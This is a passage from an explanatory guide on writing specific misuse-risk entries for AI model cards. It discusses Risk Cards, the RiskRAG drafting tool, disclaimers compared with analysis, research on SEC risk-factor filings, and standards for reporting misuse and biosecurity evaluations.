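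The developer can narrow the list further by asking who will use the model, what they will put into it, how public its output will be and what people will do with it. Derczynski and colleagues recommend these questions for choosing Risk Cards. If a model has no particular use or audience, they suggest working through the full set of cards, though they note that people don't usually use a model for everything.

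Qualitative researchers stop interviewing when new interviews no longer add anything important. A developer can apply the same rule and stop listing misuses when neither a new batch of incidents nor a reviewer who has not seen the list produces a misuse that needs its own entry. It is important to use different kinds of source, because a list that has stopped growing with one may start growing again with another. In the AHA! study, crowd workers and GPT-3 found about as many kinds of harm as each other, but together they found between 22% and 36% more than the better of the two alone. Part of that gain came from having twice as many answers, but the crowd and the model also differed in the types of harm they described.

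Grouping misuses can hide one that behaves differently from the rest of its group, and a list that has stopped growing may still be incomplete. Companies that build products on a model will see uses that its developer could not. Derczynski and colleagues say they cannot specify who should assess the risks when one organisation releases a model, another fine-tunes it and a third puts it into an app. The original developer can at least publish the date of the list, the sources searched and the areas left unexamined, so the next company knows where to begin.

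### Ranking the misuses

If risk combines the probability and severity of harm, a ranking of misuses needs both. Developers seldom know the probability of a misuse before release, and a made-up percentage would give readers false confidence. A rough ranking with a sentence explaining each position is more honest. The explanation should cover how badly the misuse would hurt victims, how many people it could affect, whether the damage is reversible, and how much the model adds to what abusers can already do.

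For the voice model, faked sexual audio might rank above faked voicemails to companies, because a company can limit its losses by checking payments, but a person can't withdraw a recording that has spread among colleagues. The clinic's dosage error might rank above both in a country where the model handles the main language badly. Another assessor could reasonably choose a different order, so the document should include the reasons for the ranking.

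The developer should rank misuses by their inherent risk, before any safeguards. Otherwise a serious misuse could drop off the list because of a filter that later fails.

### A tool that drafts the whole report

RiskRAG tries to do most of this work at once, from a description of a model to a ranked draft of its risks. Rao and colleagues first worked out what a good report needs by analysing eight papers and revising a sample report over five rounds of their sessions with developers. They settled on five requirements. A risk report should:

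- cover different types of risk that are specific to the model;
- present them in a structured way that is easy to understand;
- connect them to particular real-world uses;
- offer practical steps for reducing them;
- put them in order of priority.

RiskRAG is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and a language model writes from them. It compares the new model's description with the 2,672 Hugging Face cards that have distinct risk text and with 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, then fetches the closest matches from each. GPT-4o then rewrites the risks as short phrases that begin with a verb, and drops or adapts any that don't fit the new model.

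RiskRAG gets possible uses of the model from ExploreGen, keeps the four most likely, and matches risks to them. It draws on similar model cards for steps to reduce those risks. It ranks a risk higher if the risk applies to more of the four uses or comes from a recorded incident.

To test the retrieval, Rao and colleagues had RiskRAG reconstruct the risk sections of 215 popular model cards from the models' descriptions alone. When it used the ten most similar cards, it recovered 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything in the original cards. The researchers argue that many of the unmatched suggestions were relevant risks that developers had left out, and their own check of ten models supports this. But RiskRAG also makes clear mistakes. For one model, it listed creating misleading images as a risk, although the model can only take images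 as input and cannot generate them.

RiskRAG's sources limit its value for listing misuses. Developers rarely write about malicious use, so much of that material has to come from incidents. For a little-known generator of sexual anime images, 13 of the 25 suggested risks came from incidents. Safeguards are even harder to find in existing model cards. When three of the researchers rated RiskRAG's reports on four little-known models, they gave the steps for reducing risks an average of 2.67 out of 5, the lowest score among the five requirements.

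The ranking rule also has a weakness, because it can give a low rank to misuses unrelated to the model's most likely uses. If the four most likely uses of the voice model are audiobooks, dubbing, speech aids and telephone menus, poor results for some accents would affect all four. Making sexual audio of a former partner would not affect any of them, so it could move up the list only if an incident had been recorded.

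### What participants preferred and what they did better

Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG's reports in two user studies. In the first, 50 developers imagined wanting to use a language model in a hiring chatbot. Each read either the risk sections of an ordinary model card or a RiskRAG report, wrote an email asking their manager to approve the model, and rated the document. They then rated the other kind of document, about a different model. After seeing both, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report.

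RiskRAG most clearly outscored the ordinary cards on the range of risks (4.46 versus 3.40 out of 5) and the strategies for reducing them (4.08 versus 3.08). It also scored slightly higher on relevance to the hiring task and ease of understanding, but those differences were not statistically significant. The study therefore offers little support for the claim that RiskRAG better connects risks to a particular use, one of the five requirements. All the participants were men living in the United States, and the scores measure their opinions of the reports, not the quality of their emails.

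The second study came closer to measuring decisions. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for each of two media industry tasks, describing photographs for web pages and producing subtitles. Participants first chose based on descriptions of the models. They then read about a related incident, saw either the ordinary risk sections or the RiskRAG reports, and could change their choice. Everyone completed one task with each kind of report.

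Three of the researchers scored the participants' explanations by counting the risks and safeguards each one mentioned and rating how well it weighed the model's risks against its benefits. The table compares the results with the participants' preferences.

| Group | Preferred RiskRAG | Significant improvements in explanations with RiskRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 58% | Risks mentioned, safeguards mentioned, quality of argument |
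| Designers | 63% | Risks mentioned, quality of argument |
| Media professionals | 70% | None |

The group that liked RiskRAG most showed no statistically significant benefit. The developers improved on every measure, but only 22 of the 38 preferred it. The groups are too small to show that preference and benefit are inversely related, but the results are a good reason not to treat one as a substitute for the other.

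Because RiskRAG lists more risks and safeguards than an ordinary card, participants could mention more of them simply by repeating what they had read. The ratings of argument quality are better evidence of clearer thinking, but members of the team that built the tool gave those ratings.

These results don't show that participants made better decisions, because the researchers deliberately paired models with similar strengths and risks, so neither choice was correct. Developers changed their choice in 82% of cases after reading the RiskRAG report and 76% after reading the ordinary one, but those changes can't be counted as improvements. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either report. Rao and colleagues link a larger fall in confidence with RiskRAG to more cautious thinking, but the difference between the reports was not statistically significant.

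RiskRAG is therefore most useful to a model card writer as a source of first drafts. It may remind a developer of risks that similar models share, but the developer still has to delete the mistakes, add abusers who appear in neither collection and find most of the safeguards.

### Writing the entry

Short phrases are enough for a first list if they describe how the harm occurs. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that limit each risk to fewer than ten words. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The good example identifies the mistake and the people it harms, but a phrase that short has no room for the evidence and safeguards that readers of a model card also need.

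A Risk Card has more fields. It describes the risk, who it could harm and how, and includes supporting references and a sample prompt with the model's output. One particularly useful field lists what has to happen before any harm occurs. In the example card on leaked instructions, an outsider must extract a system's confidential instructions, recognise them as genuine and then act on them. A safeguard might work at each of these steps. However, Risk Cards are meant to apply to many models, and, as Rao and colleagues point out, they don't include safeguards. A model card entry has to add these, along with the capability of the particular model that makes the misuse possible.

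Suppose the voice model's developer has written "may be misused for deception". Using the grid, the developer identifies several kinds of deception, and the fraudulent voicemail ranks high enough for a full entry. The test results and reported cases below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster who can install ordinary software |
| Use | Leaves a voicemail in a company director's voice, telling an accounts clerk to pay an urgent invoice that day |
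| Victim | The company, and the clerk, who may take the blame |
| Harm | Loss of the payment, and possibly of the clerk's job |
| Enabling capability | Ten seconds of speech are enough, so a recorded conference talk will do. Replies are slow because the user has to type them, so a message suits the fraud better than a conversation |
| Evidence | In a listening test, 22 of 40 office workers accepted a cloned message as their own director's. Two companies have reported similar frauds using other models |
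| Safeguard | All output carries an inaudible watermark, but telephone compression often destroys it, and people who download the model can remove it |
| Advice to deployers | Before cloning a voice, ask the speaker to read out a random sentence. Warn business customers never to accept a voice message as authority for a payment |

Unlike the original phrase, the new entry would be false of a model that needs an hour of recordings or one that changes a caller's voice during a live conversation. The detail about slow replies also helps the company, because a clerk who calls the director back on a known number is likely to expose the fraud.

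The advice is for deployers, the organisations that put the model into a product or service, so it should recommend things they can do. A dubbing studio can ask a speaker to read out a sentence, which stops a customer from uploading a stranger's conference talk, but this doesn't stop a fraudster who has downloaded the model and never uses the studio's service. The warning about payments covers that case because it protects the company wherever the message was made.

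The same fields can describe misuse without malice. The clinic's entry would describe a receptionist who generates dosage instructions in a language she doesn't speak, and patients who take the wrong amount of medicine as a result. The evidence would be the model's error rate on numbers and drug names in that language. Clinics could follow the advice to have a fluent speaker check every recording before patients hear it.

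If a developer has found thirty misuses, only the most serious need a full table. The others can each have one line that gives the actor, use and victim. This keeps the document readable while still listing every misuse.

### When detail could help an abuser

Most fields in an entry this specific contain little that would be new to a fraudster. Someone planning to steal from a company already knows who the victim is and what the crime would achieve, but readers who want to protect themselves need that information. The risk of helping an abuser comes from details that save them work, such as a script that persuades clerks, settings that make a clone more convincing or the steps for removing the watermark.

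The developer can therefore check whether each sentence would help someone already intent on the misuse more than information that is easy to find elsewhere. If it would, the public version should give the result and leave out the method. For example, the developer can report that 22 of 40 office workers believed the message without printing it. Outside testers who need the full method can receive it in a restricted appendix.

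The sample prompts in Risk Cards help other people test for the same problem, but they may also produce harmful output for anyone who copies them. Derczynski and colleagues recommend leaving out the name of the model that produced each example, mainly because models change quickly. Omitting the name also makes the prompts a little less useful to an abuser. A model card can't omit it, because the card describes a specific model. If a prompt reliably gets past the safeguards, the card should describe the type of attack and keep the wording private until the developer has fixed the problem.

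How much to withhold also depends on the harm and on how people access the model. Anyone can test the downloadable voice model's watermark, so admitting that telephone compression destroys it gives fraudsters little help and stops banks from relying on it. Disclosing a flaw in a filter that runs on a private server might reveal something outsiders would have taken months to find. For biological weapons, even naming the step at which a model helps most could reveal too much, so the public entry may have to give only the type of actor, the general kind of help and the fact that a safeguard exists.

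There is no reliable way to decide the cases in between. Disclosing a weakness can let customers protect themselves, but it may also show attackers where to start, and the developer can only guess which group will use the information more. Developers also have an interest in withholding embarrassing results, and if a passage is missing, readers can't tell whether it was removed to prevent misuse or to hide a bad result. Marking each omission and letting an independent assessor read the full text would help, but everyone else would still have to trust the assessor.

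## Telling a disclaimer from an analysis

An entry on fraudulent voicemails can describe the fraud and what a company can do about it. Developers also publish text about misuse that assigns liability, forbids certain uses or recommends caution. This generic text often appears in or beside the risk section, where a hurried reader can mistake it for an assessment of the model. It can serve its own purpose well, but it is a problem when a developer publishes nothing else about a risk.

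### Four kinds of generic text

The table gives typical wording for four common kinds. The sentences are illustrations, not quotations from particular documents.

| Kind of text | Typical wording | What it can do | What readers can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As is" clause | "We supply the model as is, without warranty of any kind" | Limits what users can claim from the developer | Whether anything is likely to go wrong |
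| Acceptable-use list | "You may not use the model for fraud, harassment or impersonation" | Gives the developer grounds to close an account or sue | Which of these abuses the model makes easier |
| Advice to test | "Deployers should carry out their own safety testing" | Gives notice that the developer's tests don't cover every product | What to test and which results should worry them |
| High-stakes warning | "Do not rely on the output for medical or legal decisions without human review" | Discourages some dangerous uses | Which errors the reviewer should look for |

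An "as is" clause usually comes from the licence. Software licences had such clauses long before model cards existed, and the Apache License 2.0, which many open-weight models use, includes one. Courts may refuse to apply the clause, for instance when a consumer is injured. It also doesn't generally bind people who never accepted the licence, such as a grandparent who sends bail money after a scam call that uses a cloned voice.

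Acceptable-use lists come closest to risk analysis, because a developer has to think of an abuse before forbidding it. A company that runs its model as an online service puts the list in its terms and can close the accounts of people who break them. Some open-weight licences contain a similar list and require anyone who shares the model to pass the restrictions on. These restrictions are much harder to enforce, because the developer seldom knows who has downloaded the model or how they use it.

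A voice actor who finds "impersonation" on a list of prohibited uses doesn't learn whether the model needs ten seconds of her speech or an hour to imitate her. The developer could impose the same ban on a model that can't imitate anyone. The ban also does little to deter fraudsters, who are already breaking the criminal law. But some rules are precise enough to help honest users. For example, if the terms require a recording of the speaker's consent, a dubbing studio knows what to collect.

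Advice to test the model is sound, because no developer can test every product that others will build. But a small company may not know how to test it. In two more sentences on the card, the developer of the voice-cloning model could suggest that the company play 50 watermarked clips through its own telephone system and run the watermark detector on the recordings. If the detector misses more than a few, the company should not rely on the watermark.

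Warnings against unsupervised high-stakes use have a similar gap. Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can recognize the errors. A receptionist who doesn't speak the patient's language, for example, can listen to a whole recording without noticing a wrong dosage. The warning becomes useful once it covers which errors occur, how often, and what a reviewer has to know to catch them.

### Three questions for each sentence

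Readers can sort most risk text by asking three questions:

1. Would the sentence be false of another model?
2. Would it change what a deployer does?
3. Does it cite evidence?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long asked something like the first question about public companies' annual reports. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) gives the example of Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, which had warned that economic conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. An SEC reviewer called this warning "too broad and generic" and could not see why the risk would be unique to the company.

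A statement in model documentation should be tested against another model that the reader might choose instead. Almost any sentence about a voice-cloning model is false of a model that sorts photographs of leaves, so that comparison shows little. "This model can imitate a speaker" fails the test because it is also true of a rival voice model, while "this model needs only ten seconds of speech" may pass.

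The second question removes facts that are unique to the model but useless to its users, such as the exact number of training hours. The change in behaviour can be as large as rejecting the model or as small as adding a line to a call-centre script. For the third question, evidence can be a test result, a recorded incident or an explanation of how the harm occurs that an outsider could check. If the developer has no evidence, a plain statement that nobody has tested the point is also informative.

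The next table applies the questions to four invented sentences. The first two concern the voice-cloning model, the third a chatbot and the fourth a model that summarises medical letters.

| Sentence | False of another model? | Changes what a deployer does? | Cites evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Users bear sole responsibility for the speech they generate" | No | Hardly, though it may prompt a deployer to buy insurance | No |
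| "Telephone compression often destroys the watermark, so banks should not rely on it to detect cloned calls" | Yes, of a model with a tougher watermark | Yes | No |
| "Do not use this model for high-stakes decisions without human oversight" | No | A little | No |
| "The model left out an allergy in 9 of 200 discharge letters, so check allergies against the original" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sentence about responsibility belongs in the licence, and rewriting it won't turn it into analysis. The watermark sentence is already analysis, and the developer could complete it by reporting how many clips lost their watermark in a test. The chatbot warning needs more work, because the developer first has to find out what the model gets wrong in a particular high-stakes use.

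The three questions concern what a sentence says and can't establish whether it is true. A developer could invent the 9 missing allergies, or report an accurate figure from a badly designed test. Applying the questions to a whole entry is fairer than applying them to each sentence, because the evidence for a claim may come in the next line. To get a quick impression of a long risk section, a reader can strike out every passage that fails all three questions and see how much is left.

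### Why liability language cannot replace analysis

The argument that a developer can't substitute liability language for risk analysis has four premises:

1. People read a risk section to make a decision, such as whether to adopt the model or what conditions to set.
2. To decide well, they need to know which harms this model makes likely, who would suffer them and what would reduce them.
3. A developer can use the same liability language for a dangerous model and a harmless one.
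4. Readers can't learn which kind of model they have from text that would be the same for both.

It follows that liability language can't give these readers what they need, however carefully a lawyer drafts it.

An unusually harsh disclaimer is at most a weak sign of danger. Lawyers may write harsher terms for riskier products, but a cautious legal department or a copied licence could produce the same wording. Even a reader who took the disclaimer seriously would not know from it whether to worry about fraud or wrong dosages.

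Some readers need to know who is liable. An insurer, for example, can't write a policy for a telephone company without knowing which losses the company would have to cover. But the insurer also needs an estimate of those losses to set a price, which the licence doesn't contain.

A more serious objection is that assigning liability can itself reduce harm. If a dubbing studio expects to pay for frauds committed through its service, it has a reason to check that customers own the voices they upload. On this view, the developer can make the studio responsible and let it work out the details.

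This can work when the studio knows what to guard against or can find out cheaply. Often the developer already has that knowledge and the studio would have to repeat expensive tests to get it. The studio may not realise, for example, that a public conference talk contains enough speech to clone the speaker's voice. Responsible deployers therefore need the developer's analysis even more if the licence makes them pay for mistakes. Liability also has little effect on a fraudster who has downloaded the model and doesn't expect to be caught.

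### Why product-safety standards put warnings last

Engineers have faced a similar choice between warning people about a danger and reducing it. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, designers first make the machine itself safer, then add guards and other protective measures, and finally give users information about the remaining risks. ISO 14971, the standard for medical device risk management, follows the same order, with training alongside the safety information where appropriate.

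The order reflects how much each measure depends on the user. A sticker on a paper-cutting machine works only if the operator reads it, understands it and remembers it at the end of a long shift. A guard over the blade also protects a tired operator, but someone might remove it. A design that never brings hands near the blade doesn't need a guard.

A safer design for an online version of the voice-cloning service might require the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before the system copies the voice. Monitoring for bulk messages and a watermark would be protective measures. Advice to banks and employers would then address the fraud that still gets through. A developer who offers only the advice has skipped the safer design and the protective measures, both of which would work without the victim's help.

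The comparison has limits. These standards cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but they deal mainly with accidents and ordinary behaviour, not with criminals who want to cause harm. A guard usually leaves a machine able to do its job, whereas a voice-cloning model that can't copy voices has no purpose. If a model's weights are downloadable, users can remove many protective measures, so the developer may have to rely more on warnings or withhold the weights.

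Even so, the order can prompt readers of any warning to ask why the developer couldn't remove the risk earlier. An entry might explain that the developer put a consent check in the online service but found no way to enforce it in downloaded copies. The warning to banks would then be a reasonable last step. Without such an explanation, readers can't tell whether the warning is a substitute for work the developer didn't do.

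### The case for generic language

Developers have some good reasons to write in general terms. The maker of a general-purpose model can't know everything that others will build with it. If a model card describes twenty misuses in detail, readers may assume that anything else is safe. A sentence such as "the model may cause harm in ways we have not foreseen" is true and avoids that impression.

That sentence belongs in the document, but it works better after a specific list than as a substitute for one. Many facts about a model also matter regardless of what people build with it. For example, a bank, a school and a theatre all have reason to care that ten seconds of speech are enough, even if the developer didn't have all three in mind.

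Deployers also know their own circumstances better than the developer does. A bank knows how its customers prove their identity, how its telephone system distorts sound and how much a caller can withdraw. A developer who guesses at these details may give bad advice, so general advice to assess the risks locally can seem more honest.

The bank understands its customers, but it needs the developer to explain how the watermark works and when it fails. The developer can state that telephone compression often destroys the watermark and leave the bank to decide what that means for its helpline. If the developer gave only general advice, the bank would lack the information it is least able to discover for itself.

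Perhaps the strongest reason for writing a vague warning is the fear of lawsuits. If a developer writes that 22 of 40 office workers believed a cloned message, a defrauded company's lawyer may quote the figure as proof that the developer knew of the danger. A vague warning is harder to use as evidence. But internal test results may come out during a lawsuit anyway, and a developer who knew the figure but published only a vague warning could then appear to have hidden it.

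### Measuring specificity in company filings

Companies wrote about risk under legal pressure long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured how readers and courts respond to these disclosures. In 2005, the SEC began requiring US public companies to include a risk factors section in their annual reports (10-Ks). The SEC wanted each company to describe its own risks, but critics have long complained that the sections are mostly boilerplate.

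Hope and colleagues used software to count seven kinds of detail in these sections: names of people, places and organisations, and percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They then calculated:

Specificity = number of specific names and figures ÷ total number of words in the section

For example, "Our firm has borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft" has two specific items in seven words, for a score of about 0.29. If the company wrote that it had borrowed money from a supplier, the score would be zero. The average across the sample was 0.054, or about five specific items per 100 words, which was lower than in the rest of the annual report.

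To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate the specificity of a sample of risk sections. The students' ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.51, so the count reflects only part of what people mean by specificity.

The main test covered 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. If investors learn something from a report, the share price should move more than usual, up or down, around the filing date. Hope and colleagues therefore measured the size of each unusual price movement over three days, regardless of direction. After controlling for report length, company size and many other factors, they found larger movements when the risk section was more specific.

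The effect was small. When specificity was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between companies, the movement was 0.08 percentage points larger, compared with an average of about 4%. Trading volume was also about 2% higher, although the statistical evidence for that was weaker.

Companies that write precisely might differ from others in ways that also affect their share prices. To check, the researchers compared specificity scores from 2006 with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the sections. They found no relationship, which makes it less likely that a permanent feature of the companies explains the result.

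A second test used analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, who must estimate what a share will be worth in a good, a normal and a bad scenario. If analysts judge uncertainty well, a wider gap between their good and bad estimates should precede larger surprises in the share price. Across 627 company-years, Hope and colleagues found this pattern for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk sections, but not for the fifth with the least specific.

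In *Risk Factor Disclosures*, Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023) studied updates to risk factors in quarterly reports. They found that investors and analysts tended to underreact at first, mainly to important updates that were less specific about how the risk would affect the company. A vague warning may therefore give formal notice of a danger without making readers take it seriously enough.

Specific text about a risk can also reassure readers. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific details about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty seemed easier to understand. A bank might likewise prefer a voice model whose developer explains a particular weakness to one whose developer warns only of unspecified dangers.

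### How far the results apply to model cards

These studies support the general idea that specific risk text can help readers, even in documents that many people dismiss as boilerplate. They are much weaker support for predictions about model cards, because investors read about risks to a company's value, while readers of a model card need to know about harm to other people.

Hope and colleagues also found that companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specifically, perhaps to avoid helping competitors. The link between specificity and market reactions was statistically significant only among companies with no such spending. AI developers tend to spend heavily on research, so they resemble the group with no clear effect.

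A simple count of names and figures would be a poor way to assess model cards. The invented clause "As of 1 March 2026, Harbour Voice Ltd of Leeds accepts no liability above £100" contains a date, an organisation, a place and a sum of money in 15 words, so it scores about five times the average for company filings, yet it contains no information about misuse. "Telephone compression often destroys the watermark" describes a weakness in a safeguard but scores zero. Assessors therefore have to read for the actor, harm, evidence and safeguard, though a count may help them find passages to check.

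Generic text in company filings can still be informative. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A developer's choice of topics can likewise be informative even when the entries have little detail, provided the developer chose the topics for that model and didn't copy them.

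### What companies write about AI in their filings

Recent filings show that mentions of AI risk can grow without much detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies and found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. A language model rated the passages as boilerplate if they could appear unchanged in any report, moderate if they identified an area of risk without explaining the mechanism or response, and substantive if they gave a mechanism and concrete measures.

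Of the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk, only 67 were rated substantive, or 4.3% of all the reports that year. About 11% of the 643 were boilerplate and 78.5% were moderate. The weaker reports therefore typically raised a real topic but gave too little detail, like a model card that lists fraud without describing an example.

Jaworski and Sutton treat their ratings as approximate. In their example of a substantive passage, a company sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a particular date. An investor can check that commitment, but someone affected by the systems can't learn from it what the systems do or how they might cause harm.

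American companies show a similar pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share of companies mentioning AI risks grew from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies. The ten largest technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks and eight on risks to society.

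Those large companies often attributed societal risks to misuse by third parties and seldom acknowledged their own part in building the systems. Meta, for instance, wrote, "We may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties". That statement doesn't describe any particular practice or how the model makes it easier. It is a fair point about downloadable models, but it would be equally true of many other developers. The researchers found vague language common in all the groups they read, though they didn't measure how common.

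Copying contributes to the problem, as it does on Hugging Face. *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, a post from the law firm Allen Matkins, quotes a study of Covid-19 risk factors at 3,000 companies. The four law professors who conducted it found that companies widely copied the earliest disclosures. The SEC amended its rules in 2020 to address long and generic risk sections, but the sections at large companies still grew for a few years before their length levelled off, according to *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023).

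### Vague wording in court

Legal incentives may help explain why generic wording survives. A 1995 US law protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful" cautionary statements. The congressional report on the law indicated that boilerplate would not be enough. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risk factors the SEC requires may count as such statements, so a section meant to inform investors could also protect the company from their lawsuits.

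*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) examines whether judges follow the official preference for specific warnings. The 2018 working version covers 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate. The researchers counted names and figures in the same way as Hope and colleagues, but compared each company with its closest competitor.

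Judges were less likely to rule against longer and vaguer warnings. A company at the 75th percentile for vagueness was 13.7% less likely to have its warnings ruled inadequate than one at the 25th percentile. For length, the difference was 7.6%. When judges found warnings inadequate, they most often objected in their written opinions that the company had left out an important risk. Broad wording may have helped companies because it leaves fewer obvious gaps.

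One judge cited the length of Motorola's risk factors, more than eight pages, as a reason for accepting them. Another accepted a company's warnings partly because they were "virtually identical" to language that a higher court had approved. If lawyers know this, they have a reason to reuse approved wording even when new wording would help readers more.

The fear of specific admissions therefore has some support, but Cazier and colleagues caution that vagueness may not have caused the favourable rulings. The vaguer warnings may have been better in other ways that the researchers didn't measure. Their sample also includes only companies that shareholders had already sued, so it can't show whether specific warnings prevent lawsuits. Vague wording also carries a legal risk. Hope and colleagues note that shareholders sued the furniture retailer Wayfair in 2015 for failing to name its competitor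 Overstock in its risk factors, though the complaint alone doesn't show that a court agreed.

The legal protection for forecasts also concerns claims by shareholders who say a company misled them. A person whose cloned voice appears in sexual audio would bring a different kind of claim, and the court would ask different questions about what the developer knew and did. Shareholder lawsuits are a poor guide to how such a case would end, but they do explain why a lawyer used to working on company filings might delete the most useful sentence from a model card.

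A developer can reduce this conflict by keeping the liability clauses in the licence and the analysis in the card. The two main studies may also help developers decide which details to keep. Hope and colleagues found that figures, especially sums of money and dates, accounted for most of the link between specific wording and market reactions, while names contributed little. Cazier and colleagues found the reverse in court, where names accounted for most of the link between specific wording and unfavourable rulings.

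Both findings come from secondary analyses, and neither study concerned AI models. But they give a cautious legal department a reason to approve publishing test results. The voice model's developer could leave out the names of the two companies that reported voicemail frauds and still publish the listening test, in which 22 of 40 office workers were deceived.

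## Reporting misuse tests so that readers can check them

In the listening test for the voice model, 22 of 40 office workers believed that a message in a cloned voice came from their own director. Before relying on that figure, a bank's fraud team would want to know how many of the workers would also have believed a voicemail from a colleague imitating the director. If 20 would have, the model adds little. The team would also want to know whether the testers made, say, twenty clones and played only the best, and whether they told the workers beforehand that some messages were fake.

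Chance matters too in a sample this small. For a share p of n independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model fools 22 of 40 workers, its estimated success rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 70%. A second model that fooled 26 of another 40 workers would not clearly be more dangerous.

### What different tests can establish

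Readers also need to know what kind of test produced a figure. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the plan for an international group of biological evaluators, describes three kinds:

- A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs set tasks.
- A safeguard evaluation measures whether particular controls stop the model from giving harmful help.
- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it.

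If a chatbot refuses every question about nerve agents, that is evidence about its safeguards, but the model may still be able to answer them. A low score on a capability test rules out the capability only if the test could detect it and the testers elicited the model's best performance. An uplift result depends on who took part, so a study of biology students is weak evidence about professional virologists.

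According to NTI, none of these tests measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from a score, an assessor has to specify the attacker, the setting and the path to harm, and show that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may matter little if the attacker still has no laboratory.

Small differences in a test's set-up can change a model's score. NTI gives the example of a model's reasoning effort, a setting that evaluators don't always report. Two days after publishing its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the reported setting for Fable 5's best result on one test from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone repeating the test from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

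Safeguards can make it unclear which model a score belongs to. When Fable 5's protections flagged a request, evaluators could have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. Both approaches are reasonable, but readers need to know which one produced a score.

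The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gives this information at the start of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of specialist knowledge, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Readers can tell that these findings describe the model's capabilities and that the public service, with its filter on, might give less help.

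### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out in detail what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

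| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability in question, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample item with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the items, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards and any attempts to get past them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
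| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, with the participants' qualifications, time and tools, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term improvement, the time for review before release, and any disagreements |

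Elicitation means drawing out what the model can do. A criminal may spend weeks rewording prompts and adding tools, so a score from one plain attempt can understate the danger. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers. If the developer published only the first figure, readers would not see the gain of 16.4 percentage points.

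Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. To meet the minimum for the pass mark criterion, the developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

In another invented example, the developer sets the mark at 60%, the average for science undergraduates. It registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in solving laboratory problems, while a score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence for that skill and would require further testing. The test is multiple-choice and probably easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks the skill than a high score is that it has it.

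Readers also need a human baseline, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how experts did on the same questions. But a few poorly motivated experts would score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is, so under STREAM, developers should report how many experts took part, how long they had and how the testers motivated them. A developer may instead compare its model with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can gradually raise the acceptable level of risk, because each new model looks safe beside the last.

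An assessor gives one point for a satisfied criterion, half a point for one that is partly satisfied but meets all of its minimum requirements, and zero otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies, and they offer half points to recognise incomplete efforts. At most 23 of the 28 criteria usually apply to one evaluation, because some are alternatives. Three apply to human graders and three to automated ones, while three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without.

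Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report without losing credit, as long as they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement about them. In a sample question, they can black out a pathogen's name and leave enough text to show how hard the question is.

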